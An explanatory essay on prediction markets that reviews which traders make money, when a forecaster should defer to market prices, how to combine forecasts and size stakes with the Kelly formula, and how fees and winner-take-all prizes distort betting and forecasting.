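### Which traders make money?

Trading records cover many more people than forecasting tournaments and include what each account paid. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) analysed $338 million of purchases on Kalshi's election markets in the month before the 2024 vote, grouping users by how many trades they made.

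| Trades made | Share of users | Share of money traded | Share of presidential bets on Trump | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

The users who mostly bet against the market favourite were those who made a single trade, buying Harris contracts that cost only about 40 cents. Crane and Strumpf thought these users might have been supporting their preferred candidate or buying a longshot for the large payout.

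Their heavy loss is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks, because most of it depended on who won. Trump's price on Kalshi averaged about 57 cents that month. A group that put $27 on Trump at 57 cents and $73 on Harris at 43 cents would have lost about $53 when he won, close to the 56 percent these users lost. If Harris had won, the same bets would have made about $70. The most active users' small profit depended less on the winner, because most of the money traded by people with over 100 trades came from those who held both sides of a contract.

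Crane and Strumpf also calculated the returns for someone who trusted a poll-based model and bought one contract a day against Kalshi's price. In the national race, a bettor who followed FiveThirtyEight, The Economist's model or Silver's new model, Silver Bulletin, would have lost between 92 cents and the whole dollar for each dollar staked. This too is largely one result counted thirty times. The models were less confident in Trump than the market was, so the bettor would have kept buying Harris and lost nearly every bet when Trump won.

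In 24 races for the House of Representatives, by contrast, a trader who believed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts made 58 cents per dollar. Traders had put only $236,000 into those contracts, compared with $168 million into the two main presidential ones. Crane and Strumpf think the small sums gave people little incentive to correct bad prices, which is plausible. But they acknowledge that six days of trading are too few to rule out a bad week for the market.

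A better test of skill is whether the same people keep winning. According to TodayOnChain's *Skilled Polymarket traders are a 3% minority*, researchers tested Polymarket transactions from 2023 to 2025 by randomly reversing the direction of trades. If an account would have done about as well with its trades reversed at random, it was probably lucky. Only 3.14 percent of accounts counted as skilled winners, as did 12 percent of the top earners.

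The Jerusalem Post reports that 44 percent of the skilled accounts in the same study remained skilled. Only about 3 percent of all accounts qualified as skilled, so we would expect far fewer to remain so by chance. About 60 percent of the "lucky winners" went on to lose money in a separate sample, according to ChainCatcher's *3.14% of Polymarket players contribute over 30% of the profits*. So some traders have an ability that carries over, but past profit is a poor way to find them. Copying them is harder still, because *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) notes that a follower buys later and may get a worse price.

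People who buy unlikely outcomes tend to keep doing so, but the habit isn't profitable. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10 percent of Polymarket accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy contracts under 10 cents. Those accounts made 26.6 percent of the following month's purchases at such prices, and their returns were about as poor as those of other buyers. Accounts that habitually bought favourites did slightly worse than other buyers of favourites, so a fixed preference for either side gave no advantage.

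Successful traders make much of their money by getting better prices rather than by predicting better than the crowd. Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains* (2026) reports that Akey and colleagues found the biggest winners were right too often for luck to be a likely explanation. Many seemed to be professionals making thousands of probably automated trades. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) reports from the same research that accounts that made money tended to post an offer and wait for someone to accept it, while losing accounts tended to accept offers. Waiting gets a trader a better price on the same contract.

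*Understanding market functionality and trading success* (Schmitz and Rothschild, 2019) found a similar advantage among 6,160 PredictIt traders who bet on the 2016 Iowa caucuses, the first contests of the presidential primaries. Knowing the cheapest way to place a bet mattered more to their returns than signs that they were well informed or well funded.

Suppose contracts on Cruz, Trump and Rubio cost 40, 50 and 25 cents, which add up to $1.15 although only one can win. Someone who thinks Cruz will win can buy his contract for 40 cents and make 60 if he does. Or they can bet against both Trump and Rubio, for 50 and 75 cents. If Cruz wins, both bets pay and the profit is 75 cents. If he loses, one bet still pays and the loss is 25 cents instead of 40. The second method is 15 cents better either way, so a trader who used it could earn more than a better forecaster who simply bought Cruz.

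## When should a forecaster back their own estimate, and with how much?

Suppose someone puts Trump's chance at 29 percent and sees a market price of 18 cents. They may know something the traders don't, or the reverse, or one side may have made a mistake. The sensible stake depends on which of these is most likely, so the bettor has to decide how far to defer to the traders before choosing one.

### The case for deferring

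The strictest argument for deferring is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people had the same beliefs before seeing any evidence, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know each other's probability, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem holds because each person's probability is evidence for the other. If Ruth says 70 percent and Tom says 40, each learns that the other has seen something pointing the other way, and they can't both take that into account and keep their original estimates.

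*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four further assumptions that Aumann used in his proof without stating them. Two of these are that both people have common knowledge that they started from the same beliefs and that each of them updates by the rules of conditional probability. Traders on an anonymous exchange can't know either of these things about one another.

The theorem still makes ordinary disagreement look suspicious. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Hanson attributed most disagreement to random influences on people's beliefs and to each person's assumption that they reason better than others. People object when someone else makes this assumption, so Cowen and Hanson suggested that typical disagreements are dishonest. "Inconsistent" seems fairer, since few people notice that they are making the assumption themselves. The criticism still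 applies to contrarians who explain the crowd's opinion by groupthink and their own by good judgement.

Betting adds another reason for doubt, because someone has to take the other side. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that new private information can't give risk-averse traders a reason to trade if they have already made every trade that benefits both sides and they agree about how to interpret evidence. The only motive left is the hope of a favourable bet, and the other trader's willingness to accept is a sign that the bet isn't favourable.

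They illustrated this with an example, restated here as an election. Tom will pay Ruth a dollar if Clinton wins, and she will pay him a dollar if Trump wins. One of five clues turns up, but Ruth and Tom can't always tell exactly which.

| Clue | How often it turns up | Clinton's chance | What Ruth learns | What Tom learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
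| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose clue 3 turns up. Ruth knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she gives Clinton a two in three chance. Tom knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he gives Trump a two in three chance. Both would bet, although the race is really a toss-up.

Now suppose Tom and Ruth each consider why the other would accept the bet. If Tom had learned "4 or 5", he should realise that Ruth would refuse with clue 5, because she would know that Clinton had only a 20 percent chance. Her acceptance would therefore mean clue 4, which makes Clinton the favourite, so Tom should refuse. Ruth can work this out too, so when she learns "3 or 4" and Tom accepts, she can rule out clue 4, which leaves an even bet. Tom can rule out clue 2 by the same reasoning. If they are even slightly averse to risk, neither will bet.

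Real election markets don't meet all of these conditions. Some people buy a contract to support their candidate or for the excitement, and they will accept a bad bet. A well-informed trader can profit from them, so a willing seller isn't always a warning.

Milgrom and Stokey also concluded that, in their model, traders who have seen how the price moved learn nothing more from their own private information. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the model assumes everyone can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so leaves out how private information gets into prices.

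In experiments, that process works only partly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the traders' public information but less than half of their private information. It also cites a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly disturbed the prices in 817 prediction markets and could still see the effect 60 days later. A forecaster who disagrees with a price is therefore in a better position to bet if the disagreement rests on facts that few others have than if it rests on published polls, which the price probably already reflects.

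### Counting your own opinion once

Gregory Lewis (*In defence of epistemic modesty*, 2017) argued that people should defer to others on nearly all their beliefs, giving their own opinion no more weight than that of one other equally competent person.

Lewis imagined Adam and Beatrice, who are equally able and have heard all of each other's arguments about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80 percent sure it is, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either, and would say 60 percent. Adam has no better reason to favour himself, so he should say 60 too. If he settles on 70 because his own arguments still impress him, he counts them twice, since his 80 percent already reflected them.

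Lewis would ask a critic who calls the experts biased, "How are you better?" The critic may share the bias, or may lack it but know much less about the subject. Even a critic who discredits one group of experts should turn to the next best group. In 2016, a reader who distrusted Washington reporters could still consult the betting exchanges and FiveThirtyEight, which put Trump's chance between about 16 and 29 percent on the last two days. Those odds were a good reason to doubt the reporters' certainty, but not to expect Trump to win.

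Lewis found that even people known as correct contrarians were usually wrong when they dissented, although they did better than chance. He compared them to venture capitalists, who make many failed investments and a few very successful ones. This is a good reason not to adopt their opinions, but betting on those opinions can still be profitable, because the buyer of an 18-cent contract profits on average by being right just over 18 percent of the time. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports that AI forecasts could make money even with many losing bets. At extreme probabilities, a few correct bets at good prices more than made up for the losses.

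Lewis also acknowledged that deference can produce groupthink. Suppose Charlie's own view is 40 percent, like Beatrice's. The three independent views average 53 percent. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60 after talking to Adam, the three stated views average 60, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis recommends that people keep two numbers, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that takes other people's views into account. Publishing the first helps others combine forecasts without double-counting, and the second is the one to act on.

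### Could anyone profit by correcting the error?

The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when people can expect to do better than the experts. He thinks people should look at the incentives that produced the consensus instead of agonizing over their own competence.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a $20 bill lying on the ground. On a quiet street, the bill may well be real. If it has been on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours, it is probably fake or glued down, because someone would already have picked up a real one. Short-term prices of heavily traded shares are like the bill in the station. Anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it, so Yudkowsky accepts those prices as his own beliefs.

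Yudkowsky's main example of the opposite situation is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. When a friend asked how he could know better than its professional economists, he answered that nobody could profit by correcting them. The bank's governors received no bonus if the economy grew, and investors had already allowed for the bad policy in share prices. The bank later changed course, and real output, which had been falling, grew by 2.3 percent.

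Commenters on the chapter thought the example was weaker than it looked. One pointed out that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1992 to 2007, not far below the 2.0 percent in the United States. Another noted that Yudkowsky had taken his criticism of the bank from economists with good records, so someone following Lewis's advice could have reached the same conclusion.

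Yudkowsky's test is still useful for 2016. Nobody could make money directly by correcting a newspaper article that treated the race as over, so a mistaken article could stand until the vote. Modellers who allowed for too little polling error risked their reputations, but only after the result. But on Betfair, anyone who thought 18 cents was too low could buy contracts and push the price up. The test therefore gives us much more reason to doubt confident journalism than to doubt the price.

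Stake limits, small markets and rapid growth all weaken the pressure to correct prices. A former derivatives trader who commented on the book made money early on by buying currency options that larger banks had underpriced. In that trader's experience, such errors lasted longest when a product was new and demand was growing quickly, because many new customers were poorly informed. Prediction markets have had the same conditions in recent years, so their prices may be easier to beat than those of established financial markets.

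### When each side accuses the other of groupthink

Yudkowsky recounts a common argument for modesty, which is that if you think someone's opinion is wrong and conclude that their standards are bad, they can conclude the same about you. The 2016 argument over Silver's forecast was similar. HuffPost's Washington bureau chief accused Silver of skewing the polls, and Silver later blamed reporters for groupthink. Both accusations were about the forecasters' motives, and neither helped readers choose between HuffPost's 2 percent chance of a Trump win and Silver's 29 percent.

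To settle such a dispute, we need evidence that a neutral person could have checked before the vote. FiveThirtyEight had such evidence in the size of past polling errors and the unusually large share of undecided voters. These facts were relevant whether or not the person citing them was a conformist.

Evidence of conformity means we should give people's agreement less weight, which may make a forecast less extreme but doesn't reverse it.

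### How much should agreement count?

Suppose two analysts start out thinking a race is even. One interviews voters, the other studies registration records, and each concludes that Clinton has a 70 percent chance of winning, or odds of 7 to 3. If their errors are unrelated, each has found separate evidence for Clinton, so we can multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, an 84 percent chance. Averaging their forecasts would give 70 percent, which is too cautious.

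If both analysts got their 70 percent from the same poll, the second forecast adds nothing, and the combined forecast should stay at 70 percent. Most real cases fall between fully shared and fully independent evidence. Suppose the published polls put the odds at 4 to 1 for Clinton, and each analyst also has private evidence that doubles them. Both analysts would say 8 to 1, or 89 percent. Someone who knew all the evidence would say 4 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, which is 94 percent. Multiplying the two analysts' odds would give 64 to 1, or 98 percent, because it counts the polls twice.

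Forecasters usually make this adjustment with log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) give a formula that they credit to Baron and colleagues (2014). It averages the forecasters' log odds, multiplies the result by a number d and converts it back to a probability. A d above 1 makes the forecast more extreme than the average. In the example of the two analysts, d should be 1 if they share all their evidence and 2 if they share none.

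The Good Judgment Project used a similar adjustment in the forecasting tournaments it won. According to a slide in Tetlock's *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?* (2016), the adjustment should be larger when the forecasters are more diverse. People with different backgrounds and sources are more likely to have separate evidence.

The 2016 models mostly used the same polls. FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71.4 percent chance, the Upshot 85 and Daily Kos 92. Averaging their log odds gives 84.5 percent. Treating them as independent evidence, starting from even odds, gives 99.4 percent, close to the Princeton Election Consortium's forecast. Readers who took the models as independent confirmation of one another made roughly this mistake.

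Even a moderate adjustment can be too much when forecasters share an error. Alur and colleagues set d at the square root of 3, about 1.73, which would have raised the 84.5 percent to 95 percent and worsened the Brier score from 0.71 to 0.90. One election is not enough to conclude that 1.73 is generally too high, but these models were not based on the separate evidence that would justify it.

The adjustment did help Alur and colleagues, but for a different reason. Their forecaster combined several runs of an AI language model, and such models tend to give probabilities too close to 50 percent. Making the forecasts more extreme corrected this bias and improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108 on one set of questions.

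### Does the estimate already include the price?

The same reasoning applies to a bettor who disagrees with the market. Suppose an 18-cent price reflects all the public polls, and a bettor pays for a private poll whose result is twice as likely if Trump wins as if he loses. The odds of a Trump win double from 18:82 to 36:82, a probability of about 31 percent. This estimate already includes the price, so the bettor has no reason to move it back toward 18 percent. Theo, who commissioned his own polls in 2024, may have been in this position if his polls were good.

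A bettor can also have separate evidence for a few hours, before traders react to the news. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* describes a Kalshi contract that paid if the American football quarterback Kirk Cousins stayed with Atlanta or retired. It was trading at 78 cents, but reports that day indicated that he meant to keep playing and would go to Arizona. An AI forecaster that combined these reports had an advantage over the price.

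A bettor who took 29 percent from FiveThirtyEight's model was in a weaker position. The model's 29 percent and the traders' 18 percent were based largely on the same polls, and the model didn't take the traders' opinion into account. A sensible belief therefore lies between the two estimates.

### The Kelly stake

A bettor who knew that Trump had a 29 percent chance still shouldn't spend all their money on 18-cent contracts. They would multiply it by more than five if he won, but they would lose everything 71 percent of the time. The Kelly stake, named after the researcher John Kelly, is the share of one's money that makes it grow fastest over many bets. For a contract that pays a dollar, the formula is:

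stake = (belief − price) ÷ (1 − price)

With a belief of 0.29 and a price of 0.18, the stake is 0.11 ÷ 0.82, or 13.4 percent of the bankroll. Someone with $1,000 would spend $134 on 745 contracts. They would have $1,611 if Trump won and $866 if he lost.

Trump's win therefore multiplies the bettor's money by 1.61, and his loss multiplies it by 0.87. Each result also multiplies the odds that 29 percent, rather than 18 percent, is the right forecast by the same number. Before fees, a Kelly bettor's money grows over time only if their forecasts have a better logarithmic score than the prices.

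Many bettors stake half the Kelly amount, which here is 6.7 percent. This equals the full Kelly stake for an estimate of 23.5 percent, the midpoint between one's own estimate of 29 percent and the price of 18 percent (0.055 ÷ 0.82 = 6.7 percent). Likewise, staking a third of the Kelly amount is the same as giving one's own estimate a third of the weight and the price two thirds.

The table shows why a smaller stake is safer for someone who may have overestimated Trump's chance. It gives the average compound growth per bet over a long run of similar bets, before fees.

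| Trump's true chance | Growth with the full Kelly stake | Growth with half the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | +3.7% | +2.8% |
| 23.5% | +0.2% | +1.0% |
| 20% | −2.0% | −0.2% |
| 10% | −7.9% | −3.5% |

If the 29 percent estimate is right, the half stake gives up about a quarter of the full stake's growth. If the true chance is 23.5 percent, the full stake earns almost nothing. If it is 20 percent, the contract is still worth 2 cents more than its price, but both bettors lose money over time because they stake too much.

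Bettors can also stake too much by treating one disagreement with the market as several. Suppose that person also found 18-cent contracts on Trump winning Pennsylvania and Michigan, put the chance of each at 29 percent, and staked 13.4 percent of their money on each of the three contracts. If Trump was bound to win all three or lose all three, they would have 40 percent of their money on a single event. Repeating bets like this would shrink their money by about 6 percent per bet in the long run, even if 29 percent was right. The same polling error could affect all three contracts, so a cautious bettor would set one total stake and divide it among them.

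Evidence on whether such rules help is still limited. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) used past markets to test rules for choosing bets, sizing them and controlling risk, with the same AI forecaster throughout. The rules materially improved the results, but the sample was modest and the findings are preliminary.

### A measured case of blending

Half the Kelly stake is a rule of thumb, but with enough past forecasts, a forecaster can measure how much weight their own estimates deserve. Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater did this for their AI forecaster. They tested it on 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, asking for a forecast on five dates while each market was open, for a total of 1,610 questions. The system could search the news but not look up market prices.

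The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. Alur and colleagues then found that the best-scoring weighted average of the two forecasts gave the system 33 percent of the weight and the market 67 percent. When they tested this method on questions they had left out of the calculation, it scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone. Including the system helped because its errors were different enough from the market's.

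The system's measured weight was uncertain, with a plausible range of 12 to 47 percent, and it depended on the questions. On an easier set of 76 questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. The best blend gave the system 87 percent of the weight but scored slightly worse than the system alone. A forecaster therefore can't adopt the one-third weight without knowing how their own record compares with the market's.

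If a forecaster's own estimate deserved one third of the weight in 2016, a 29 percent estimate and an 18-cent price would give a belief of 21.7 percent and a stake of 4.5 percent of the bankroll. People without a track record should probably give their own estimates less weight, especially since experiments suggest that people overweight their own information, though researchers disagree about how much.

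The 2024 results compiled by Crane and Strumpf also suggest that the right weight varies by contest. The poll-based models did badly against Kalshi's presidential prices, but FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi on control of the House, with a Brier score of 0.233 against 0.264. That comparison covers a single contract traded on 21 days of the study. A trader who believed Polymarket's prices made 73 cents per dollar against Kalshi on the national presidential race, but lost money in the races for governor. These results come from one election, so they are a poor basis for setting weights next time.

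### Fees, spreads and tied-up money

A bettor using the Kelly formula should enter the full cost of a contract, which is usually higher than the quoted price. Suppose the last trade was at 18 cents, the cheapest contract on offer costs 19 and the fee is about a cent, as it was on Kalshi until April 2025. The buyer then pays about 20 cents. The 18-cent price is still the better guide to what traders believe, so the bettor should blend their estimate with 18 and then calculate the stake using 20.

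| Weight on one's own 29% | Blended belief | Stake at 18 cents | Stake at a full cost of 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 13.4% | 11.3% |
| Half | 23.5% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| One third | 21.7% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| One tenth | 19.1% | 1.3% | None |

Two cents of costs reduce the most confident bettor's stake by about a sixth and more than halve the stake of someone who gives their own estimate a third of the weight. With costs, half the Kelly stake no longer equals the stake for a belief midway between the bettor's estimate and the market price. Halving the 11.3 percent stake, for example, gives 5.6 percent, which is too much for someone whose blended belief is 23.5 percent. It is safer to blend the estimate with the price first and then calculate the stake.

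PredictIt's charges on winnings and withdrawals were much higher. On the morning of the 2016 election, a Trump contract there cost 22 cents, and after those charges a buyer would break even only if Trump's chance of winning was about 25.1 percent. FiveThirtyEight put his chance at 29 percent, so a bettor who trusted it and the market equally would have estimated 25.5 percent and expected almost no profit.

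Similar costs mattered in 2020. Crane and Vinson, cited by Crane and Strumpf, found that a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts that year would have profited against PredictIt's prices only on near-certain contracts. So the profit from betting on Biden was not typical of what the model's followers could have earned.

Waiting for a contract to pay also has a cost, which is larger for people who back favourites. If a bettor could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, holding an 18-cent contract for five months adds about 0.8 cents to its cost, and holding an 82-cent contract adds about 3.4 cents.

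### When only the winner gets a prize

The advice so far applies to a forecaster who wants accurate forecasts or steady growth. A contest that rewards only the top score gives people a reason to publish forecasts they don't believe.

Suppose ten contestants all think Clinton has a 71 percent chance of winning, and the best Brier score on this single question wins a prize, which is split if there is a tie. If all ten say 71, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one says 72 instead, that contestant gets the whole prize if Clinton wins, which they all think is 71 percent likely. The others have the same reason to exaggerate.

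The exaggeration stabilizes when about seven contestants say 100 percent and three say 0. Each contestant then has about a 10 percent chance of the prize. Anyone who honestly says 71 percent can't win, because the seven score better if Clinton wins and the three score better if Trump does. More questions make such extreme forecasts riskier, but someone who is behind late in the contest still has a reason to gamble.

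The prize rule causes this problem, because the Brier score rewards honesty when each person is paid according to their own score. An organizer with only one prize can still reward honesty by drawing the winner in a weighted lottery. With ten contestants, each person's chance of winning could be 10 percent plus a tenth of the difference between the Brier scores (the others' average minus their own). In the example, if the other nine said 100 percent, an honest forecaster would have an average chance of 10.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for joining them.

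Fame can work like a winner-take-all prize, because journalists seek out the person who called an upset and ignore those who gave it a 29 percent chance. Forecasters who worry more about being wrong alone have an incentive to stay close to everyone else. Knowing what a forecaster stood to gain from being bold therefore helps a reader judge how seriously to take a bold forecast.

Trading leaderboards create the same temptation. Suppose 100 traders all give Trump a 29 percent chance, and 99 of them make the Kelly bet on him. If he wins, each of the 99 multiplies their money by 1.61, while the one who stakes everything multiplies it by more than five. That trader has a 29 percent chance of topping the leaderboard and a 71 percent chance of losing everything, with the same forecast as everyone else.
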